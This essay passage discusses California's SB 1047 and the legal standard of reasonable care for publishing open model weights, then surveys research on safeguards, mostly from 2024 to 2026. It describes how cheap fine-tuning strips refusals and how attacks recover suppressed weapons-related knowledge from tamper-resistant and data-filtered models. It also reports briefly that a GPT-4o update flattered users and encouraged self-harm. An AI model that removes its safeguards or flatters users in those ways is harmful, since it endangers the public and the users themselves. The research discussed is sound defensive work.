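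A court would probably have followed the sponsors' intention. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, and excluding cheap fine-tunes would have left out the derivatives that worried people most. The protocol also had to address fine-tuning whatever it cost. Even under the literal definition, the Attorney General could have argued that the original model, which the bill certainly covered, had materially enabled whatever the cheaply fine-tuned copy did. A developer facing a large penalty would have answered that it was entitled to rely on the words of the statute.

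The sponsors' interpretation leaves a smaller gap. Once computing became cheap enough, someone could have used more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model and spent less than $10 million. The result would have cost too little to be a new covered model and used too much computation to be a derivative. Neither the original developer nor the person who fine-tuned the model would have had duties specific to that version, unless the Government Operations Agency had raised the limit on operations, which it could have done from 2027.

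## August and September 2024: whether a standard of conduct is attainable for open release

After the August amendments, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, a standard that judges their conduct and does not require them to guarantee a result. Opponents replied that a developer publishing weights still could not meet the standard, or could not tell whether it had. Supporters answered that everyone else was already held to it. The two sides often talked past each other because "attainable" can mean several things, and different evidence applies to each.

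### The case that any developer can take reasonable care

Calvin noted in his overview of the amendments that what counts as reasonable care depends on the situation. A developer about to publish weights knows that it will soon lose control of them. Its duty is therefore to do what it still can, which is to find out what determined people could do with the model, add the safeguards that are worth the burden, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

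Mowshowitz stressed that the standard does not require a developer to prove that a model is safe, ensure that nothing ever goes wrong, take the greatest possible precautions, or make any unreasonable effort. He gave the same answer to people who said that users would always find ways around a model's safeguards. In his view, a careful developer should assume that some will succeed and test the model on that assumption.

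Some supporters of the bill also supported open weights. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, an essay in the newsletter Accountable AI, praised Meta's releases and still backed the bill, because developers would not have to "guarantee safety or take every conceivable precaution". They would have to take the care expected of a normal organisation facing an identified risk of at least $500 million in harm. The essay's assurance that Meta would not be responsible for versions of its models run by others was too broad. It was true of the shutdown duty, but the duties of care covered derivatives regardless of who held them.

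Supporters also argued that the law already required all this. According to Brookings, the bill mostly clarified a duty that AI developers already had under tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, so it would affect open release only where that law did not already impose a similar standard. Mowshowitz argued against the bill's opponents that it would restrict only release plans that were already negligent. He still thought the bill was worth passing because it would give courts a company's safety documents, let the Attorney General sue, and state explicitly that derivatives count.

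The dilemma assumes that developers already owed a duty of care to people harmed by strangers who misused their models, which was uncertain. Makers of fertilizer and handguns had escaped liability because courts found that they owed no such duty. A developer of open models could hope for the same result, though with less confidence in California than in New York. SB 1047 would have removed that defence in cases brought by the Attorney General. Opponents therefore had some basis for expecting the bill to create new liability, although what they stood to lose was protection from liability for carelessness.

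Suppose Meta could do nothing to stop people using one of its Llama models to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz held that Meta would not be responsible if those people could have caused it just as well by other means. Otherwise, Meta had a problem to solve before it published the weights. He accepted that, on this view, a developer that could not solve such a problem should not publish.

### The coalition letter and the members of Congress

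On 27 August eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and TechFreedom, asked Governor Newsom for a veto in a letter published as R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They accepted that the bill's supporters had adopted the amendments in good faith, but thought it was still a basic mistake to regulate the development of models instead of their misuse. They described the new duty as one to "provide" reasonable care "that their models won't create harm". That wording fits "assurance", the term that "care" had replaced, so the coalition seems to have still understood the duty as a promise about results.

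The coalition then quoted eight Californian members of Congress, who had told Newsom that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" and "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy. But they wrote on 15 August, before the committee amended the bill, when the text still required reasonable assurance and certificates of compliance. Even that text did not require complete control of users, and a reasonable care standard is further from requiring it.

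The point about privacy is stronger for hosted models than for open ones. A developer that publishes weights cannot monitor its users, and testing a model before upload does not intrude on anyone's privacy. The duty would reduce privacy only indirectly, if it led developers to host models they would otherwise have published.

The coalition also called the harms "entirely theoretical", since no third party had yet misused such a model to cause mass casualties. The absence of past misuse is some evidence that a harm is unlikely, and a reasonable person takes fewer precautions against unlikely harms. But the bill concerned later and more capable models than the 2024 ones on which this evidence was based.

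Two of the eight members, Lofgren and Eshoo, wrote again on 19 August, after the amendments. They welcomed the added flexibility but still opposed the bill, because AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and the available standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". After the change of standard, this objection remains much stronger than the one about controlling users. A developer can run the best test that exists and learn little from it. Under a reasonable care standard, the developer is not at fault for the poor state of the science, but the model is no safer as a result, and a reasonable person would take that into account before doing something irreversible.

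Lofgren and Eshoo doubted that a California restriction would achieve much, because a developer elsewhere could publish a similar model and Californians could download it. They preferred federal control of the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These controls would help whether or not anyone published a dangerous model, but they would not stop a cyberattack, which doesn't require those tools.

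### Three meanings of "attainable"

Someone who says reasonable care is unattainable for open release may mean that the developer has no lawful course of action, that it cannot publish weights and still take reasonable care, or that it cannot know beforehand whether a court will agree that it took reasonable care.

Supporters are right that the amended bill did not demand the impossible. A developer could always comply by not publishing the weights, and the bill did not order developers to recall copies from strangers' computers. But a developer that releases nothing also never breaks a guarantee about released copies, so the option to withhold does not distinguish reasonable care from a guarantee. If withholding the weights were the only way to comply, opponents could fairly call the bill a ban on large open models.

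Whether a developer can publish a model's weights and still take reasonable care depends on the model. The developer can do so with a weak model that experts have tried and failed to make dangerous, but not with one that would give a terrorist real help once its safeguards were removed. Most disputes would concern models between these extremes, where the answer depends on the size of the risk, the burden of reducing it and the value of the release.

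### A worked example

A hypothetical developer wants to publish a model's weights. The release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a $500 million harm that would not otherwise happen. One safeguard costs $200,000 and halves the risk. Another costs $5 million and halves the remaining risk. The table applies the Hand formula to each safeguard, then repeats the calculation for a 1-in-10 chance of the same harm.

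| | 1-in-1,000 chance | 1-in-10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without safeguards | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Loss prevented by the $200,000 safeguard | $250,000 | $25 million |
| Further loss prevented by the $5 million safeguard | $125,000 | $12.5 million |
| Safeguards that reasonable care requires | The cheaper one | Both |
| Chance of harm that remains | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40 |
| Expected loss that remains | $250,000 | $12.5 million |

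At 1 in 1,000, the developer must install the cheaper safeguard, because $200,000 is less than $250,000, but it need not spend $5 million to prevent an expected loss of $125,000. If it publishes the weights with only the cheaper safeguard and the harm happens, it has broken any guarantee it gave but has probably met its duty of care, even though it knowingly left out a precaution that might have prevented the harm.

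Withholding the weights would have prevented the remaining expected loss of $250,000, but the benefits of open release would have been lost too. For a model that cost over $100 million to train, those benefits are very likely worth more than $250,000, so the developer can release the weights and still take reasonable care.

At 1 in 10, the developer must install both safeguards, and there is still a 1-in-40 chance of a $500 million harm, an expected loss of $12.5 million. The only remaining safeguard is withholding the weights, which is reasonable if the extra value of open release over the best alternative, usually hosting the same model, is less than that loss. That extra value might be large if researchers and small companies need the weights themselves, or small if most users would be equally happy with a hosted service.

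Most of the harms that worried the bill's supporters were larger than $500 million. A 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 billion disaster has the same expected loss as a 1-in-10 chance of a $500 million one, so a developer cannot dismiss the risk of release just because a disaster is unlikely. The example also depends on the safeguards continuing to work after strangers have the weights. If they fail, the developer with the 1-in-10 risk imposes an expected loss of $50 million, not $12.5 million.

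Real developers do not know these probabilities, but they may not need precise ones. The $5 million safeguard is worth its cost only if the initial chance of harm is above 1 in 25, so a developer that estimates 1 in 1,000 can be wrong by a factor of almost 40 and still be right to leave it out. The cheaper safeguard is worth its cost above 1 in 1,250, which is so close to the estimate that a small error could change the conclusion. A sensible developer would install it anyway, because $200,000 is little to pay to avoid a dispute over whether it was needed.

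### How carefully to act and whether to act at all

Courts often decide whether someone should have taken an extra precaution, but seldom whether a person who took every reasonable precaution should have gone ahead at all. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the law professor and economist Steven Shavell explained this difference by separating the level of care from the level of activity. Drivers take care by keeping to the speed limit and watching the road, and their level of activity is how many miles they drive. More miles mean more accidents, but careful drivers do not pay for the accidents they still cause, so they have no financial reason to drive less.

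In a footnote to a later article, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), he gives the example of a driver who spends $50 on taking proper care during a trip that still imposes an expected loss of $70 on other people. The trip is socially worthwhile only if the driver values it at more than $120, but under negligence law a careful driver will make it whenever it is worth more than $50 to them.

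Courts could close this gap by asking whether the trip was justified, but they would need far more information than they need to judge how somebody drove. Shavell asked in 1980 how a court could decide how many miles a person should drive. The Restatement (Third), as he quotes it, says that negligence claims about "the actor's entire activity are uncommon".

This habit could matter a great deal for open release. Suppose in the 1-in-10 case the developer would gain $8 million from publishing the weights. It spends $5.2 million on the two safeguards and comes out $2.8 million ahead, while other people bear an expected loss of $12.5 million. If a court examined only the safeguards, it would find the developer had been careful. The claim that tort law already demands reasonable care would then be true but unhelpful, because the developer's mistake was the decision to publish, which the court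 did not examine.

A court might still examine the decision to publish. Shavell expected courts to judge the level of activity when they could easily see what it ought to be, and a release that offered the public little and carried a high risk of disaster might be such a case. The victims could also argue that hosting the model instead of publishing its weights is a precaution. A developer can usually supply a model either way, so a court could compare the two, whereas a driver cannot make a trip without driving. The court would also be assessing a single decision rather than thousands of separate trips.

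SB 1047 would have made this question explicit by prohibiting release where an unreasonable risk remained. This prohibition added to ordinary negligence law, and open-source advocates had good reason to focus on it.

Shavell's preferred remedy for dangerous activities is strict liability, which would make the developer pay the $12.5 million on average and so discourage the release. But the driver in his example receives the benefit of the trip, whereas much of the benefit of open weights goes to people who pay the developer nothing. If the release also gave outsiders $20 million of value, strict liability would still deter it, even though it would be worth making on balance. Negligence law is in principle better suited to this problem because a court can count benefits to outsiders, though it can do so only if it is willing to consider the release as a whole.

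### Whether a developer can know beforehand that it has been careful

The critics had a stronger case when they complained about uncertainty. Dane Grace of the cybersecurity company Brinqa, quoted by SC Media, asked of the new standard, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" In *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which 228 people signed, the entrepreneur Danielle Fong commented that nobody could simulate everything an AI model might do and that reasonable care was "insufficiently clear".

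Supporters largely conceded the point. The Accountable AI essay admitted that there are no bright lines in AI safety, even for developers doing their best. Mowshowitz wrote that reasonable care ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means", after hearing the arguments and expert witnesses. He considered the alternatives worse. Companies could game a government checklist, and strict liability would ignore how careful they had been. Developers who wanted the government to confirm in advance that they were complying would have to accept government approval before release, which most of the bill's opponents would have liked even less.

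A legislature can also take a middle course and declare that a company has taken reasonable care if it follows a list of practices. In 2024 that would have been difficult for open weights because specialists had not agreed on which practices to list.

Doctors and builders also work without knowing exactly how a jury would judge them, but they have many decided cases about similar work. Developers in 2024 had no comparable body of decisions about publishing weights. They also could not bring an earlier release up to a standard that became clear later.

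In a comment on the veto letter, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, predicted that companies would have to guess what courts would find reasonable, and that the safest guess would be "to do exactly what everyone else is doing". Because anyone who tried a new approach to safety would risk enormous liability if it failed, he expected safety practices to stop changing and an "AI Safety monoculture" to develop.

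The bill's comparison of rival developers' protocols partly supported this fear, although a better protocol would have counted in a developer's favour. Mowshowitz mentioned the opposite danger, that common practice in the industry might itself be reckless. Both problems arise when courts treat common industry practice as the standard of care.

Shavell's 1980 article supports part of Chilson's conclusion for a different reason. If courts do not consider whether a firm did enough research into safety technology, negligence law gives the firm too little reason to do that research. This is a serious problem for open models, which badly need safeguards that survive modification. But the release prohibition would have helped counter this problem, because a developer that could not lawfully publish a capable model with existing safeguards would have had a strong commercial reason to invent better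 ones.

### Judging a release after a disaster

Even a clear standard is hard to apply fairly once the outcome is known, because people who know that something happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect with 76 Stanford undergraduates and a fictional dispute about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge each winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%. Some students heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before the city had decided. The others heard matching evidence at a trial, after the city had chosen not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

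At the planning meeting, 24% of the students would have hired the operator. At the trial, 57% found that the city should have hired the operator. The judge warned some of the trial group about hindsight and told them to consider how events might have turned out differently. Of those students, 56% held the city responsible, compared with 58% of those who had no warning.

The students decided alone, without a jury's discussion, and received no instruction on the burden of proof. The researchers admitted that the missing instruction might have enlarged the effect. Still, the students had an exact rule, agreed costs and only one number to estimate. A jury considering a released model would have to estimate the probability and size of the harm, the effect of each safeguard and the value of the release.

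Later research found the same pattern on a larger scale. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, by Kneer and Skoczeń, reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one scenario, a strawberry farmer spends money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. Participants told that a flood then killed a worker and his two children rated the flood as more likely, and the farmer as more negligent, than participants told that the river stayed low. Professional training does not seem to remove the bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which judges showed it in a criminal case, although earlier evidence on judges was sparse and inconsistent.

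These experiments support Andrew Ng's fear that a jury might condemn a developer that had sincerely tried to be careful. If jurors treat a disaster as proof that the risk was obvious, the developer is in practice held to a guarantee of safety rather than to reasonable care. Kamin and Rachlinski expected potential defendants to respond by spending more on precautions than the risk justified. For a developer of open models, the simplest excessive precaution is to keep the weights private, so hindsight bias could prevent some reasonable releases.

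But developers also have reasons to take too little care. Mowshowitz pointed out that a lawsuit can at most bankrupt a company, even if the disaster costs far more than the company owns. Kamin and Rachlinski suggested that foresight may be biased too, because people might underestimate the likelihood of events that have not yet happened. If so, some of the students at the planning meeting underestimated the risk of a flood. Anyone who dismisses a catastrophe as theoretical because it has never occurred may be making the same mistake.

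Kneer and Skoczeń compared several ways to reduce the bias. It shrank somewhat when participants estimated the probability of harm before they learned the outcome, or when they thought about other possible outcomes. It shrank most when an expert told them how likely the harm had been beforehand. A developer can prepare such evidence by having independent specialists assess the risk before the upload and keeping their report. The test records and risk assessments that SB 1047 required would also have shown a court how the decision looked at the time.

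Such a report would probably help less at a real trial than the expert did in the experiments. A hydrologist can estimate the chance of a flood from decades of river levels, but there was no such record for open models, so the two sides could have found respectable experts whose estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom did not address this debate in his veto message of 29 September. He accepted that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers should adopt safety protocols, and that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He worried that the bill's size and cost thresholds could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and mentioned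 the national security guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing.

Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement released by the California State Senate.

Newsom came closest to discussing the standard of care when he wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. This fairly describes duties that did not vary with the risk, such as the annual audit, but it describes reasonable care poorly, because reasonable care requires little when little can go wrong. Mowshowitz, commenting on the message in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, wrote that the safeguards in question mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it.

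Newsom's argument about smaller models could even support a wider duty for developers that publish weights. Small models are cheaper to train and easier for strangers to run, and SB 1047 would have covered almost none of them. A law based on a model's danger rather than its training cost might cover more open releases than the bill did. Newsom did not say what such a law should require of a developer that cannot recall its model, and his veto left that question to ordinary negligence law.

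## 2024 to 2026: which precautions survive the release of weights

A victim who sues for negligence has to name a precaution that a careful developer would have taken and that would have lowered the risk. In 2024, a victim could name few such precautions for released weights, apart from keeping them private. Stripping a leading open model's safeguards took only 45 minutes and less than $2.50, so Brookings thought a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restriction.

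Most of those safeguards were refusals, and a model that refuses to answer still has the relevant knowledge in its weights. Refusals and the filters that some developers publish alongside their models still protect people who use the model as supplied, but neither stops a determined attacker.

### Training a model to resist modification

In August 2024, while legislators were amending SB 1047, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) presented a method called TAR, for "tampering attack resistance". The paper's legal argument for the method was that a developer might unintentionally breach the duty of reasonable care if malicious people could easily customise its model to cause critical harm.

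TAR starts from a model whose dangerous knowledge the developer has already suppressed. The developer simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, each step being one adjustment of the weights, and measures how far the attack succeeded. It then changes the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less, and repeats this up to 750 times. In simplified form, the training minimises

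a × (success of the simulated attack) + b × (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set how much each part matters. Without the second part, the developer could resist every attack by filling the model with random numbers.

The team tested TAR on Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions test expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for weapons knowledge, but are not dangerous themselves. Guessing scores 25%. On biology, the unprotected model scored 70.5%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 attacks, while with the best competing method the score rose back to 61.3%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was much less effective at protecting refusals. After attacks, the protected model still complied with 63.9% of attempts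 to extract harmful answers, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, then repeated three of the original attacks five times each, varying only the randomness. The published results fell within the range they found, so the original team had reported its tests accurately. But in the best run of each attack, the biology score rose above 60%, close to that of the unprotected model, so the suppressed knowledge was evidently still there. TAR had also made the model reluctant to answer harmless biology questions. According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR team had claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a revised version of the TAR paper, the team claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

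They also objected to averaging over attacks, since an attacker can try many and needs only one to work. The benchmark *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by reporting two figures for each of 21 open models, one for the worst attack and one for the average.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers should describe safeguards the way safe makers describe safes. A safe rated TL-15, for example, withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Such descriptions make claims about safeguards more honest, but delay helps less once a model is published. Fifteen minutes helps a bank because a guard may arrive, whereas nobody will interrupt a person fine-tuning a copy at home. One success is enough, since altered copies spread, so removing a safeguard has to be hard enough to deter everyone capable of it.

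Newer defences have not solved the problem. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen of them and tested six on four open models under three settings, for a total of 72 runs. Each run continued the same harmful training for longer than such tests usually do, and in all 72 the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. The average rise was 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model under the harshest setting, the six protected versions finished within 0.013 of the unprotected one. However, one defence kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability, which would make it less useful to a criminal. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences can "delay or disrupt" an attack but that developers should not treat them as durable.

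They trace the weakness to the order of events. The developer has to fix its defence before release, based on limited assumptions about the attacker, and the attacker then decides how long to train. Better engineering may make the attack harder, but it cannot change that order. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* likewise accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. In tests by independent researchers, no method applied after a model's main training had withstood more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Policy advice has been slow to reflect this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open models, still recommended TAR as a promising approach, though it called such methods early-stage and technically demanding.

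### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also remove documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked largely at EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

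Their software first searched every document for terms taken from a collection of 24,453 papers related to biological threats. About 8% of the documents in the main training data contained at least two of the terms. The strict filter discarded all of these. A milder one sent some of the flagged documents to a small language model, trained to distinguish threat-related material from ordinary biology, and kept those it cleared. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

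The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the harder of two sets of biology questions, where they could not compare the possible answers, they scored no better than chance. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related biology, in about 10,000 steps. The models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models with safeguards added after training. Unrelated fine-tuning quickly undid one of the best alternative safeguards, but it did not restore any of the filtered knowledge.

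O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 steps is enough and admit that it is not very many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. If each processor rents for $3 an hour, that is roughly $100, which is 40 times the $2.50 that Brookings cited but still affordable for an individual. They think good training material may be the real obstacle, because the WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost would stop many lone attackers but not a government or a rich group, whose model might then leak.

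Filtering also fails in some cases however well the developer does it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model answered well, so a user who connects it to a search engine can supply some of what the filter removed. They argue that a person who can find the passage can read it without the model. That argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project in which the model has to find, compare and apply hundreds of papers. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, nobody had directly tested whether a large model without knowledge of a subject uses such material less well than a model with that knowledge. A second safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the filtered models from using the passages, but no defence withstood the team's combined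 attacks.

Filtering also does little about behaviour that needs no special knowledge. When earlier researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on precise scientific facts because these appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up insults, or a willingness to help with anything, almost anywhere. Computer security is a harder case because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge, and it is not yet clear whether a filter can separate what attackers need from what defenders need.

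The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, and this often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

Later work has extended filtering but also cast doubt on it. Dangerous passages often sit inside useful documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to protein models with between 35 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses without harming their work on other proteins. The same paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but describes protecting open models as an unsolved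 problem.

In the same month, October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, questioned whether filtering had caused the resistance at all. They define a model's recovery time as the number of training updates an attacker needs to bring its error on harmful material below a chosen level. To certify the model against a family of attacks, a developer needs a number B for which

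B ≤ recovery time under the fastest attack in the family

They prove that a measure of how much harmful information the model holds cannot supply B by itself. In one mathematical example, a model that holds none recovers in a single update. How much the model holds does not determine how fast it learns, just as a Spanish speaker who knows no Portuguese will learn it much sooner than someone who knows neither language.

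Rosati and colleagues then attacked the published *Deep Ignorance* models. After 293 updates, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% on the questions used to train it, and the filtered model reached 58.5%. With an extra measure that needed few resources, the filtered model reached 69.3%. On questions it had not seen, it scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, but with only three runs of each, the gap could be due to chance. They suggest that filtering may give little or no resistance of its own. That goes further than their evidence, because they trained for a small fraction of the original 10,000 steps and mostly measured how fast the models learned multiple-choice answers. But they have shown that a developer cannot guarantee that filtering will withstand at least 10,000 steps of training.

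In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report a possible improvement. Using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they filtered the data and pushed the model away from the unwanted subject at intervals during its main training. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as for a model protected by filtering alone. The figure comes from particular attacks on a small model, so Rosati and colleagues' objection applies to it too.

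### Testing the worst version before release

A developer that cannot rely on its safeguards can still find out how dangerous the model would be without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Other developers had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful prompts, which is weak evidence of what a modified copy can do. For example, on one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss model scored zero because it always refused, while a version that OpenAI had trained for harm beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

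The team imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's own best training methods on gpt-oss. It trained one version to refuse almost nothing and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, and kept all of them private.

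OpenAI compared the results with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of danger. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the harmful version beat o3 on one, by one point, and did worse on the other three. It also did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model.

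Training for hacking made little difference. The original gpt-oss already complied with the hacking tasks, and it failed for general reasons, such as stopping too soon or wasting time on slow commands. Without hints, neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated attacks on a computer network. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A patient attacker can make that many attempts on a private copy of the software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

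OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the adversarially trained model had not reached "High" in either field. The company then published the weights.

This is the best example so far of a developer investigating derivatives before they exist, with more money and skill than most attackers have, but it cannot show that nobody will do better. The team acknowledged that its training data were limited and its software tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by adding back the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Tests of this kind set a lower bound on the danger, as O'Brien and colleagues say of their own attacks. They also go out of date quickly. The August 2025 result covers one model and the methods of that time, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach "High" if progress continued at a similar pace.

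The study also weakens a common defence of open release, that a new model adds little risk beyond that of existing ones. Other open models scored close to gpt-oss on most biology tests, so its marginal risk was small. That risk may have been even smaller than it looked, because the team did not give the other models the same harmful training. But Wallace and colleagues warn against judging releases by marginal risk alone, since a series of small steps can make open models dangerous without any one release standing out. If each of ten releases improves on the last by 5%, the tenth is 63% better than the starting point, yet each developer can truthfully say that it added little.

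OpenAI's own filtering had no clear effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the data this way. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, where the strict filter removed every document it flagged. It suggests that a developer cannot claim much credit for filtering unless it shows what it removed and what the model failed to learn as a result.

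The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* now treats worst-case fine-tuning tests as necessary before release and asks developers to give auditors full access to the weights. But by October 2025, gpt-oss was the only one of ten widely downloaded model families whose documentation reported such tests, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

### Staged access and licences

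A developer can host a model before publishing its weights, first for a few testers and then for the public, and keep the controls of a hosted service during that time. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

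The developer can also let outsiders fine-tune the hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that a developer using this as a trial would want to leave the fine-tuning unrestricted to see realistic misuse. For a model meant for open release, this is the closest the developer can come to observing derivatives while it can still withdraw them. But a serious attacker could wait for the weights, so a trial without incident is better evidence about ordinary users than about terrorists.

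Some technical arrangements fall between hosting a model and releasing it in full. The developer can keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that it works only with inputs the developer has processed. None is ready to replace an ordinary release. Attackers can often reconstruct the withheld part if it is small, and current encryption methods work on models with tens of millions of parameters, while the larger gpt-oss model has more than 100 billion.

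After release, a developer can still use licence terms to forbid certain uses, sue someone who breaks them, or ask a website to take down an offending derivative. This can influence companies that have a reputation and assets to protect, but it does nothing to stop an anonymous attacker. Enforcement also depends on recognising the model. Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether one model descends from another, but checking a whole platform would take millions of comparisons. Ordinary modifications can remove hidden marks in a model's output. A badly written licence can also reduce safety. Some developers' terms, for example, discourage outside researchers from testing safeguards in good faith.

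### Which harms a releaser can reduce in late 2026

Developers who release weights now have precautions that make a real difference, mainly against harms that depend on scarce scientific knowledge. The evidence is best for biological weapons. Strict filtering probably keeps a useful model out of reach of some people with little money or expertise, even if its advantage is smaller than *Deep Ignorance* first suggested. It would at most delay a well-funded attacker. Filtering is also cheap. If it costs 1% of a $100 million training budget, or $1 million, it pays for itself by lowering the probability of a $500 million harm by 0.2 percentage points. A fair calculation would also include the loss to legitimate biologists, who would have a less knowledgeable model.

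For cyberattacks, no safeguard inside the weights is supported by comparable evidence. The useful precautions are testing the most dangerous version of the model and keeping the weights private if the results are alarming. Precautions are less effective against abusive text and images, because producing them depends more on having a model that does not refuse requests than on having one with expert knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that modified open image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

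Some harms do not require anyone to modify the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Filtering and resistant training do not address this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. The only precaution known to work for such a model is to withhold the weights.

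| Precaution | Acts before or after release | Evidence that it lasts | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and companion filters | Added before, meant to work after | None against a determined user; Brookings cited removal for under $2.50 | Protect only people who leave them in place |
| Training to resist modification | Added before, meant to work after | Weak: TAR did well in its own tests, but Qi and colleagues recovered most of the knowledge, and six other defences lost ground in all 72 runs | Can reduce general ability; delays more than it prevents |
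| Filtering training data | Done before, effect continues after | Best available: resistance over 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, though Rosati and colleagues largely erased the advantage in short tests | Fails if users supply the information; does little about toxicity; uncertain for hacking |
| Suppression during main training | Done before, effect continues after | Over 20 times the resistance of filtering alone in *DETER* | Tested with medical knowledge; the 20-fold result is for a small model |
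| Worst-case testing | Before | Informs one decision; the result ages as attackers' methods improve | Shows a lower bound on danger; helps only if the developer is willing to withhold |
| Staged access | Before | Ends with the upload | Attackers can wait for the weights |
| Licence terms and tracing | After | Depends on finding and identifying the user | Little effect on anonymous or hostile users |
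| Withholding the weights | Before | Lasts while the weights stay secure | Loses the benefits of open release |

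## 2025 and 2026: laws that require disclosure instead of care

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group on frontier AI. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess their models. Senator Wiener put many of these ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026 to resemble California's.

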